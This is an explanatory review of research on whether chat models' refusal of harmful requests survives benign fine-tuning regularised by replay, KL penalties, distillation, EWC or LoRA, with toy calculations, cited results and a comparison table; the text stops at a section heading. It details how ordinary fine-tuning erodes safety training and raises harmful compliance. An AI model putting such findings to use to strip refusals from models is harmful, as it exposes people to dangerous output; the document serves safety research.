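# Does refusal survive fine-tuning that is regularised to preserve general capability?

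## Refusal, fine-tuning and the ways of holding a model in place

*Refusal behaviour* is a chat model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe or a script for defrauding pensioners. Developers add it late in training, and further training can weaken it. This can happen even with *benign fine-tuning*, which is further training on data that contains no harmful requests or answers. A company might do this to make a model better at writing database queries or summarising German news. Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. To limit this, researchers may mix earlier data into the new training, add a penalty for moving away from the original model, or restrict how the weights can change. Training with any of these methods is *regularised fine-tuning*. It is usually meant to preserve *general capability*, meaning performance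 on broad tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A model can keep its scores on these tests and still become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### How a model learns to refuse

*Pretraining*, the first and longest stage of a model's training, teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. This objective does not favour refusing requests.

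The next steps turn the predictor into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the standard version. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained the model directly on about 13,000 of these examples, in a step called *supervised fine-tuning*. Contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, the assistant answered more prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to favour answers that the reward model scored highly.

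None of this produces refusals by itself, because refusals come from the examples a developer chooses to include. During training, the InstructGPT team prioritised helpfulness, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and left the harder design decisions to later work.

Developers now deliberately include safety examples in fine-tuning data. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of models with fully open training data. Safety collections supply 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts (about 5%) in the supervised data for its Instruct models, and 26,671 of the 259,922 prompts (about 10%) in the preference data, where each prompt has a better and a worse answer. Not all of these examples are refusals, since one collection also pairs harmless prompts that look suspicious with helpful answers.

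How much each training stage contributes varies by model. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct scored 92.1 on its developers' safety tests after supervised fine-tuning and 89.5 at the end, so the later stages did not raise its score. Olmo 3 Think, a related model that reasons at length before answering, scored 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 68.8 after reinforcement learning, and 83.6 when the developers ran the reinforcement learning for about three times as many steps.

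### Three things people mean by "original training data"

Several of the remedies replay a model's original training data, and that phrase has at least three meanings.

It can mean the pretraining text, which is mostly ordinary documents, and any refusals in it are incidental. The boundary between pretraining text and instruction data has blurred a little, because developers now often add instruction data in *midtraining*, a late stretch of pretraining on selected material, as in Olmo 3. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds safety training at that stage and checks whether it survives later supervised training on general prompts alone.

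It can also mean the supervised examples, which contain refusals, often scattered through collections that look general. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, used general instruction data from the Olmo family and had to remove every row derived from one safety collection, plus every reply that opened with a refusal.

The third meaning is preference or reward data. In a preference pair, a refusal is typically the preferred answer. *How I Aligned Your Model* builds its pairs by sampling several answers to each harmful prompt and keeping the prompt only if the model produced both a natural refusal and an unsafe completion. Anyone who replays such data must keep the pairs intact or use only the preferred answers, because the rejected ones are harmful. The prompts used for reinforcement learning may have no written answers, as in InstructGPT, so there is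 no refusal to replay.

The meanings get mixed up in practice. *Safe RLHF* (2023) includes a "pretraining" replay term in its training recipe, but computes it on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, because the pretraining data was not accessible. Alpaca is also one of the datasets discussed below that weaken refusal.

Access is also a problem for the other two kinds. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) note in *GR-SAP* that developers rarely disclose their safety data, even when they release the weights. Of the four models used in the paper, only OLMo 2 came with its training corpus. Even with full access, a random sample may contain few refusals. A random sample of 500 examples from Olmo 3's supervised data would contain about 26 from the safety collections.

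### What fine-tuning changes, and what gets lost

Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the model that already refuses, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Ordinary fine-tuning starts at $\theta_0$ and minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{task}}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

For each batch of examples, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to the wanted answers, then changes each weight slightly to raise it. After thousands of such steps, the weights have moved from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0+\Delta\theta$. The loss includes only the coding question, but the same weights also produce the answer to a request for malware, so $\Delta\theta$ affects both answers.

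*Catastrophic forgetting* is the abrupt loss of an earlier task as a network learns a later one. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain that it happens because training on task B changes weights that were important for task A. They showed this with handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Once training moved to a second shuffle, accuracy on the first dropped and kept dropping. Interleaving examples of both tasks prevents this, which is the idea behind replay. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applies this account to refusal, with safety training as task A and the user's fine-tuning as task B.

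This line of work began with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, for a single pass over ordinary instruction datasets. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and counted the share that got a 5. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, that share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. On a second text dataset, Dolly, it rose to 23.9% and 12.1% respectively. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Mixing 250, 500 or 1,000 refusals into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still far above the original 5.5%. The paper suggested two possible causes, forgetting and an inherent tension between helpfulness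 and harmlessness. If the cause is forgetting, reminding the model of its safety training should fix the problem, but if it is the tension, a dataset full of compliant answers might weaken refusal even in a model that has forgotten nothing.

### The regularisers

All but one of the methods below add a second term to $L_{\text{task}}$, with a coefficient that sets its strength. They differ mostly in which prompts or weights that term covers.

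**General replay** keeps training the model on earlier or broad data while it learns the new task:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{general}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

When the replayed data is pretraining text, there is no prompt, and the term is the usual next-token loss. InstructGPT used this form during reinforcement learning to undo drops on public language benchmarks. It protects behaviour on text similar to the replayed text, so it protects refusal only to the extent that the replayed text contains refusals.

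**Refusal replay** has the same form with a different dataset: harmful requests paired with refusals, often alongside benign look-alikes paired with helpful answers.

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{refusal}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Refusal replay protects behaviour on harmful prompts, and also on harmless prompts that resemble them if the replay set includes some. The sets can be small. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) adds 350 harmful and 150 benign prompts to every 5,000 task examples. Fang and colleagues make replay data a fraction $r$ of the mix, which is equivalent to a coefficient of $r/(1-r)$, or one ninth at their default of 10%. Because the replayed answers can come from outside the model, refusal replay can leave a model refusing more than it did before fine-tuning.

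**Logit distillation** trains the model to reproduce the original model's raw output scores, called logits, on chosen examples:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim B}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - z\rVert_2^2\big],$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the current model's logits and $z$ the stored ones. The method comes from Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, who worked on image classifiers and preferred logits to probabilities because converting one to the other discards information. A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary at every position, so each example carries far more signal than a bare target answer. Distillation protects whatever prompts are in the store $B$. Alssum and colleagues fill it with unsafe prompts and refusals. What it preserves there is the original model's behaviour, faults included: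 where that model was inclined to comply, distillation keeps the inclination.

**A KL penalty** is a cost that grows as the model's output probabilities depart from the original model's:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{KL}}}\Big[\sum_y p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree exactly. Reinforcement learning recipes such as InstructGPT's use the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over answers that the new model produces, and subtract the penalty from the reward. In both cases the penalty directly protects behaviour only on the prompts where it is measured, the set $D_{\text{KL}}$. It protects behaviour on other prompts only if the effect carries over to them. The penalty is closely related to logit distillation on the same prompts,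 and Buzzega and colleagues note that minimising one is equivalent to minimising the other under mild assumptions.

**Learning without forgetting (LwF)** records the original model's outputs on the new task's inputs and penalises drift from them:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{task}}}\Big[-\sum_v q_{\theta_0}(v\mid x)\log q_\theta(v\mid x)\Big].$$

Here $v$ runs over the possible outputs, and $q$ is the model's probabilities after a smoothing step that gives more weight to unlikely outputs. Without the smoothing, the term differs from a KL penalty on the fine-tuning prompts only by a constant. Alssum and colleagues match the model's last internal activations instead of its outputs, also on the user's data. LwF is attractive because it needs no old data. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) warned that new-task images may sample the old task poorly,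 though the method still worked well in their vision experiments. Benign fine-tuning data contains no harmful requests, so it doesn't sample refusal of them at all, and a model can stay close to the original model on every prompt the penalty covers yet stop refusing harmful requests.

**Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** works on weights instead of outputs. It ties each weight to its old value with a spring, stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task:

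$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2.$$

The stiffness $F_i$ is the diagonal entry for weight $i$ in the *Fisher information*, a matrix that describes how strongly a small weight change in each direction alters the model's outputs on given data. In the digit experiments of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, giving every weight the same stiffness slowed forgetting but constrained the weights too much to learn the new task, and the Fisher weighting fixed that. Stiffnesses computed from encyclopedia text hold in place the weights that matter for that text, so holding the weights behind refusal requires computing $F$ on harmful requests and refusals.

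**LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) adds no term to the loss. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k},\; r\ll\min(d,k).$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank $r=16$, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed it to save memory and storage, not to preserve the model's existing behaviour. It doesn't protect the model's responses to any particular prompts. The original weights $W_0$ stay intact on disk, but the model runs on $W_0+BA$, and the low-rank change $BA$ can still be large or point in a direction that matters for refusal.

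### Three outcomes to measure

The first is general capability. The score on the fine-tuned task can't be used to measure it, because a model can get much better at German summaries while getting worse at arithmetic.

The *harmful compliance rate* is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully:

$$\text{harmful compliance} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{harmful}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is harmful}].$$

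Papers usually call this the attack success rate, even when nobody is attacking. A classifier or another language model normally does the judging. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests ("how do I kill a Python process?") that the model refuses:

$$\text{over-refusal} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{safe}}}\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is a refusal}].$$

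Any one of these measures can look good while another gets much worse. A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero, and so does a model too broken to write a usable answer. Qi and colleagues suspected a similar problem when extra passes over the data did not raise harmfulness further.

Refusal also needs to be measured before fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that, at that stage, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 52.1% of their harmful requests, compared with 5.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Preserving Mistral's behaviour perfectly would therefore preserve many harmful answers. Llama refused 72.4% of the harmless prompts in one over-refusal test and 4.8% in another, so an over-refusal figure is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

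### Preventing the loss and repairing it

The regularisers above act during fine-tuning and are meant to stop refusal from eroding. Other defences prepare the model beforehand, so that later training does less damage. In repair, a developer takes a fine-tuned model that has lost some of its refusal and trains it on refusals again or edits its weights. Repair gives different evidence from prevention about whether refusal *survives*, because a repaired model can have a low harmful compliance rate even if its original refusal vanished completely during fine-tuning.

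Refusal replay is hard to classify under this distinction. Its timing makes it prevention, since it runs during fine-tuning, but it also teaches refusal afresh at every step, so a good final score could reflect either refusals that lasted or refusals the model has just relearned. Logit distillation on the same prompts is a somewhat cleaner test, since its only target is what the original model already did.

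## Why protecting average behaviour can leave refusal unprotected

Every regulariser that acts on a model's outputs averages over some set of prompts, and that average can stay low while behaviour on a few rare prompts changes completely. A lemma from Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, makes the problem exact. They treat refusal as a *skill* with its own distribution $D_{\text{ref}}$ of prompts and ideal answers, which here means harmful requests and the refusals a developer wants. The loss of the skill is the drop in the average log-probability of those answers after fine-tuning:

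$$\Delta u=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Now suppose the original model already gives the ideal answers with the ideal probabilities. Averaging over ideal answers is then the same as averaging over the original model's own answers, and the drop turns into a KL divergence:

$$\Delta u=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ref}}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

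The KL penalty uses the same divergence as the lemma, in the same direction, but averages it over whichever prompts the developer chose, while the lemma averages it over harmful requests. If a share $s$ of the penalty's prompts are harmful and the average divergence across the whole set is $K$, the average divergence on the harmful ones can be as large as $K/s$. If the set contains no harmful prompts, the penalty doesn't bound the divergence on harmful requests.

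Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, argue that a model whose outputs on earlier data stay the same should perform just as well on any task that overlaps with that data. This argument covers refusal only if the earlier data overlaps with the requests the model should refuse. The method in *Replay on Demand* (2026) has the same limit. It adjusts the amount of replay during continued pretraining based on the loss on replayed examples, so it can react only to forgetting that raises that loss.

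Fang and colleagues give an upper bound on the safety gap under refusal replay. One term in the bound shrinks as the replay weight grows. The other terms depend on how far the replayed prompts and answers differ from the original safety prompts and answers, and increasing the weight does not reduce them. Because this is an upper bound, it allows refusal to fail when there is a mismatch but does not prove that it will.

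### Three small calculations

Suppose 0.1% of the prompts behind a KL penalty are harmful, and fine-tuning cuts the chance of a refusal on them from 99% to 1%. If each answer counts simply as a refusal or not, the divergence on a harmful prompt is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx 4.5\ \text{nats},$$

a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If nothing else changes, the average over all prompts is 0.0045 nats. With a penalty coefficient of 1, any accompanying improvement of more than 0.0045 nats in the task loss would pay for the near-total loss of refusal. The same average spread evenly over every prompt would describe a model that had barely changed: by Pinsker's inequality, which limits a shift in probability to the square root of half the divergence, no behaviour could move by more than about 5 percentage points. The divergence over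 full answers, word by word, can be larger than 4.5 nats but never smaller, so the true average could be several times 0.0045 and still look negligible.

Sampling makes this worse because it can leave refusals out of the replay data entirely. If a developer draws 500 replay examples at random from data in which 0.1% are refusals, the chance of drawing none is $0.999^{500}\approx 0.61$. It would take about 3,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Drawing fresh examples for every batch would eventually include refusals, but they would still carry only a thousandth of the replay weight. At the 5% share of safety examples in Olmo 3's supervised data, a random sample of 500 would almost certainly include some.

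For the effect on weights, take a model with just two, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero. The new task pulls both towards 1, general capability depends on $a$, and refusal depends on $b$:

$$L_{\text{task}}=\tfrac12\big[(a-1)^2+(b-1)^2\big],\qquad L_{\text{general}}=5a^2,\qquad L_{\text{refusal}}=5b^2.$$

Fine-tuning on the task alone moves both weights to 1 and raises the general and refusal losses to 5 each. Adding the general loss as a replay term changes the condition for $a$ to $(a-1)+10a=0$, which gives $a=1/11\approx 0.09$, and leaves $b$ at 1. General loss falls to 0.04, so a general-capability benchmark would show almost no decline, but refusal loss stays at 5.

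In real models, different behaviours share weights. Suppose the loss on general data also depends slightly on $b$, through an extra term $0.25b^2$. The condition for $b$ becomes $(b-1)+0.5b=0$, so $b$ falls to 0.67 and refusal loss falls to 2.2. General replay then partly protects refusal, but only because the general data happens to depend on $b$ too.

| Training objective | $a$ | $b$ | Task loss | General loss | Refusal loss |
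|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| With general replay, separate weights | 0.09 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 5 |
| With general replay, shared weights | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 2.2 |
| With ten times the general replay, shared weights | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| With general and refusal replay, shared weights | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Increasing general replay tenfold preserves most of the refusal in this model. Adding a direct refusal term reduces task performance by about the same amount and leaves a quarter of the loss in refusal.

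All of this assumes that training on the task changes $b$. If it didn't, refusal would survive without any regulariser. It isn't obvious why training on German summaries would change the weights behind refusal.

### How a benign task reaches those weights

Qi and colleagues found that refusal weakened after one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca. This would almost never happen if fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a random direction has only about $d/n$ of its squared length inside any fixed $d$-dimensional subspace. For a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 directions that matter for refusal, that is about one part in 8 million. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning updates are far from random, and that their direction changes as training proceeds.

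Near the original weights, the refusal loss is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\Delta\theta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information computed on harmful requests. Let $P$ be the projection onto the $d$ directions in which $F$ is largest, and $g$ the gradient of the task loss. The *Alignment Instability Condition* has three parts.

1. *Low-rank sensitivity.* Refusal is sensitive to a few directions. Each of the $d$ directions has curvature of at least $\lambda$, and the curvature in all the others adds up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
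2. *Initial orthogonality.* The task gradient at the start barely touches those directions: $\|Pg(\theta_0)\|\le\varepsilon$.
3. *Curvature coupling.* The gradient turns towards them as training proceeds: $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g(\theta_0)\,g(\theta_0)\|\ge\gamma$.

The product $\nabla g\,g$ in the third part is the rate at which the gradient changes along the path of training. The two-weight model shows what it does. Replace the task loss with

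$$L_{\text{task}}=\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12 b^2-\tfrac12 ab.$$

The slope in $b$ is $b-a/2$, which is zero at the starting point, so the first step changes only $a$, and anyone checking for a conflict with refusal there would find none. As soon as $a$ grows, the slope turns negative and $b$ starts to increase. Early in training, $a\approx t$ and $b\approx t^2/4$, so the refusal loss $5b^2$ grows as $0.31\,t^4$. By the end of training, $b$ has reached 0.67 and the refusal loss has reached 2.2.

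The general proof takes the same route. Springer and colleagues model training as gradient flow, in which the weights slide continuously downhill, and expand the path in time:

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=-t\,g(\theta_0)+\frac{t^2}{2}\nabla g(\theta_0)\,g(\theta_0)+O(t^3).$$

Inside the sensitive directions, the second part of the condition makes the first term small, and the third part guarantees that the second term isn't. Weighted by curvature, the drift is therefore at least $\gamma t^2/2$, less a linear term of order $\varepsilon t$ and a cubic remainder. The refusal loss grows as half the square of the drift, so quadratic drift gives a loss of roughly $\gamma^2t^4/8$. That is the fourth-power law. (The corollary as printed also multiplies by $\lambda$, but $\gamma$ already includes the curvature, and the proof arrives at $\gamma^2t^4$.)

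Under such a law, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16, which could make a smooth process look like a sudden collapse. Suppose refusal has fallen from 99% to 90% by step 10. If the law held that far, which the theorem doesn't guarantee, refusal would fall to 50% by about step 17 and 1% by about step 28.

Experimental evidence supports the view that a clean start is not enough. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled the gradient from harmful training data. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them raised its harmful compliance rate from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Avoiding direct conflict helped, but refusal still largely failed. However, the training was harsh. It updated every weight over five passes, and a comparable run on random examples lowered the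 model's MMLU score by almost 14 points. Low similarity to a harmful gradient is also only a rough proxy for the second part of the condition.

Springer and colleagues conclude that methods which project updates away from sensitive directions offer only temporary protection. Their theorem doesn't establish that, because it applies to unconstrained training. A method that removes the sensitive component from every update, not just the first, keeps the drift in those directions at zero for as long as it runs, just as it would hold $b$ at zero in the two-weight model. The remaining danger is that the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move. The theorem doesn't show how much damage that would do.

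General replay can also protect refusal indirectly, through curvature coupling. In the version of the two-weight model with the $ab$ term, adding $5a^2$ for general replay holds $a$ at 0.09, and $b$, which moves only because $a$ does, stops at 0.05. Refusal loss is then 0.01 instead of 2.2, even though the general data doesn't depend on $b$. General replay may therefore protect refusal well if fine-tuning damages it through weights that general data holds in place, but hardly at all if the task changes the refusal weights directly. We can't tell from the algebra which of these happens in a real model.

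### How far the theorem reaches

The lemma assumes that the original model answers every harmful request ideally, but released chat models do not. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 7.3% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. On those requests, moving away from the original behaviour could be an improvement, so divergence no longer measures loss. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues relax the assumption, requiring only that the refusal loss rise at least quadratically in every direction near the start. The model must still start at a local optimum for refusal, since otherwise a small step in some direction would improve it. Post-training balances refusal against helpfulness and much else, so there is little reason to expect it to stop exactly at such an optimum.

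Gradient flow is an idealisation too. Practical training takes finite steps on small batches, usually with an optimiser such as AdamW that rescales each weight's step separately, so an update can have a component in the sensitive directions even when the gradient has none. Flow seems to describe slow training reasonably well. In 6-million-parameter models, Marek and colleagues found that training behaved increasingly like a flow as the learning rate fell, and that further cuts gave little extra protection against forgetting. Higher rates caused more forgetting, consistent with what Qi and colleagues saw for refusal, and the theorem does not cover damage from large steps.

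The argument also holds only within a window of time, because the linear term can cancel the quadratic one at the start and the cubic remainder dominates later. Springer and colleagues also show that rotation of the sensitive directions subtracts a further quadratic term, so $\gamma$ has to be large enough to outweigh it.

The last step of the proof has a more awkward problem. The quadratic formula for refusal loss has an error of order $\|\Delta\theta\|^3$, and the weights as a whole move in proportion to $t$, so the error is of order $t^3$. For small $t$ this is larger than $t^4$, so the lower bound can be negative in the period the law is meant to cover. It would help to assume that the early movement leaves the refusal probabilities exactly unchanged to first order. The cubic error then vanishes as well, because a divergence can't be negative on either side of its minimum. The loss would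 start at fourth order or higher, but with additional terms that the published proof does not work out.

Even a repaired law would give only a minimum rate, with an unknown constant. Springer and colleagues never measure $\gamma$, because computing it takes too much compute for models of this size. They do find the concentrated curvature that the first part requires. Their score for the overlap between weight changes and sensitive directions tracks harmfulness in full fine-tuning, but not clearly with LoRA. Guo and colleagues also find concentrated curvature, though they report that safety training makes it much flatter. Neither group plots refusal loss against training time to look for a fourth-power relationship.

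Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "inevitable", but this applies only where all three parts of the condition hold. Their results include cases with no visible loss. They scored answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or 100 grade-school maths problems.

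### Elasticity, a rival explanation

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the fragility of safety training to the amount of data behind it. They use the term *elasticity* for a model's tendency to revert towards the distribution it learned in pretraining when something disturbs it.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. The paper proves that as a small later fine-tuning dataset grows, the model's compression of the alignment data worsens faster than its compression of the much larger pretraining data. The difference in speed is on the order of the ratio between the sizes of the two datasets, so with 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast. The paper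 compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. This result would explain how a model can keep its MMLU score and lose its refusals.

The theorem does not account for the order of training, which is strange for a theory of fine-tuning. It treats the model as fitting all three datasets at once, so the pretraining text still influences the model directly. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss contains only $D_3$, and pretraining can influence the result only through the weights it produced. The proof also requires every dataset to follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

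They tested the idea in two ways. For *resistance*, they saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained them on each other's answers. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse, though once by only 0.0002. That fits the theory, but the earlier checkpoints' answers may just have been easier to predict. For *rebound*, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers lost safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models (Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining text.

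These rebound results bear only indirectly on benign fine-tuning, because unsafe answers push the model away from refusal whether or not pretraining pulls it back. The spring analogy alone would also suggest that more safe training makes the spring stiffer and the fall slower. Ji and colleagues attribute the faster fall to the greater distance from pretrained behaviour.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, study something closer to the benign case. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, choosing examples with either the largest gradients or moderate ones, and measured how far the outputs diverged from those of the pretrained and original chat versions. With large-gradient examples, Qwen-2.5-7B's divergence was 0.14 from the pretrained version and 0.25 from the chat version. With moderate-gradient examples,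 the figures were 0.18 and 0.17. Its harmful compliance rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with large-gradient examples and to 5.8% with moderate-gradient ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, although even the version trained on large-gradient examples stayed much closer to the chat model than to the pretrained one.

So movement towards the pretrained model coincided with loss of refusal, but it is unclear whether an elastic force was pulling the model back. The large-gradient examples were mostly short-answer tasks, where a chat model's long answers differ most from the target. Learning to answer briefly could make a chat model look more like its pretrained version without any elastic force. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights. They found modest correlations in the final layer and none in the middle layers, and call that evidence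 preliminary.

If elasticity is real, replaying pretraining text may weaken refusal. Next-token replay trains the model to reproduce text that contains few refusals, which would reinforce the pretraining behaviour that the model already tends to return to. A KL penalty on the same passages instead trains the model to match the outputs of the original model, which refuses. When Marek and colleagues taught a small Llama chat model a hardware language, next-token replay of substitute pretraining text made forgetting on knowledge tests worse than no replay, while a KL penalty on that text almost eliminated it. They suggest that the text came from an unfamiliar distribution, which the model then had to learn. They did not measure refusal.

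### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

One test is to fine-tune at a low learning rate, record the log-probability of refusals to a fixed set of harmful requests every few steps, and plot how far it has fallen against time on logarithmic axes. The fourth-power law predicts an early slope of about 4. A task that overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start would give a slope of 2. Elasticity predicts a slope nearer 1, because in the theorem of Ji and colleagues the fit to alignment data worsens at a steady rate from the first additions of fine-tuning data. It also predicts that the decline will level off as the model nears its pretrained behaviour. A model that did not start at an optimum for refusal could also give a slope of 1, so a second test would be needed to distinguish this from elasticity.

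Existing curves are too coarse to decide this. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on grade-school maths without any replay, its harmful compliance on one benchmark rose from 10.5% to 21.5% in the first 3,000 steps, then only to 22.9% by step 7,000. This levelling-off is consistent with elasticity but doesn't establish it, because the fourth-power law concerns a much earlier stretch of training and any rising percentage has to flatten eventually.

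The two accounts also differ on how much the choice of task matters. The coupling $\gamma$ is specific to each pairing of model and task, whereas the elasticity theorem mainly concerns the amount of data. The evidence here favours coupling, or at least something specific to the pairing. When Springer and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 100 maths problems, its harmfulness score rose from 1.24 to 3.42, the largest increase among its three benign datasets. The same kind of sample raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B only from 1.11 to 1.38, the smallest increase among its three.

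After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring harmful compliance back to zero. Such an easy recovery would be expected if fine-tuning had moved the model a small distance along a few sensitive directions. If the model had instead gone most of the way back to its pretrained state and become resistant to alignment, recovery would probably have been harder, unless the 10 examples simply taught it to refuse very broadly.

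Elasticity more clearly predicts that adding safety material to the pretraining data will make refusal harder to remove. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), models learned to reflect on whether a response was safe, either in post-training only or in pretraining as well. Adversarial fine-tuning quickly erased the behaviour when models had learned it only in post-training, but it lasted longer when they had learned it in both stages, as predicted. Both versions held up under benign fine-tuning, so we can learn little from the comparison about this more ordinary case.

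The most useful experiment for choosing a regulariser would fine-tune one chat model on one benign task, replay the same pretraining passages with either a next-token loss or a KL penalty, and measure harmful compliance in each case. Under the elasticity account, the next-token version should lead to more harmful compliance than the KL version, and perhaps more than no replay at all. Under the curvature account, either version could help, depending on how strongly it restrains the weights through which the task affects refusal.

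## Experiments with regularisers that are not built from refusals

Testing whether refusal survives fine-tuning that preserves general capability requires a regulariser, a broad capability test and a set of harmful requests. Most published experiments lack at least one of these.

Guo and colleagues' experiment has all three elements, if LoRA counts as a regulariser. Alssum and colleagues tested methods designed to prevent forgetting, but measured capability only on the new task. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared KL penalties with reinforcement learning and tested refusal as one of 15 aspects of behaviour. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) studied a related failure, in which a model starts giving malicious answers to everyday questions. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung,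 Pandia and colleagues, 2026) measured how replay and KL penalties affect other abilities but did not test refusal.

| Study | Models | Fine-tuning data | Regularisers | Capability tests | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca or Dolly, 100 to 5,000 examples | LoRA, sharpness-aware training | MMLU and two other broad tests | Harmful compliance |
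| Alssum and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B | Maths, film reviews or code | EWC, LwF, model merging, stored refusals | The new task only | Harmful compliance, over-refusal |
| Elcock and colleagues | Four chat models, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Competition maths or programming | KL penalty on the task data | The new task, MMLU | Refusal among 15 aspects |
| Kaczér and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Subtly harmful code or advice | KL penalty on the task data, general replay | Separate benign tasks | Malicious answers to everyday questions |
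| Jung and colleagues | Mainly OLMo-2-7B | Code, medicine, emotional support, instructions | Data selection, replay, KL penalty | The new task, MMLU | Stereotyping and truthfulness, not refusal |

### LoRA can keep test scores steady while refusal fails

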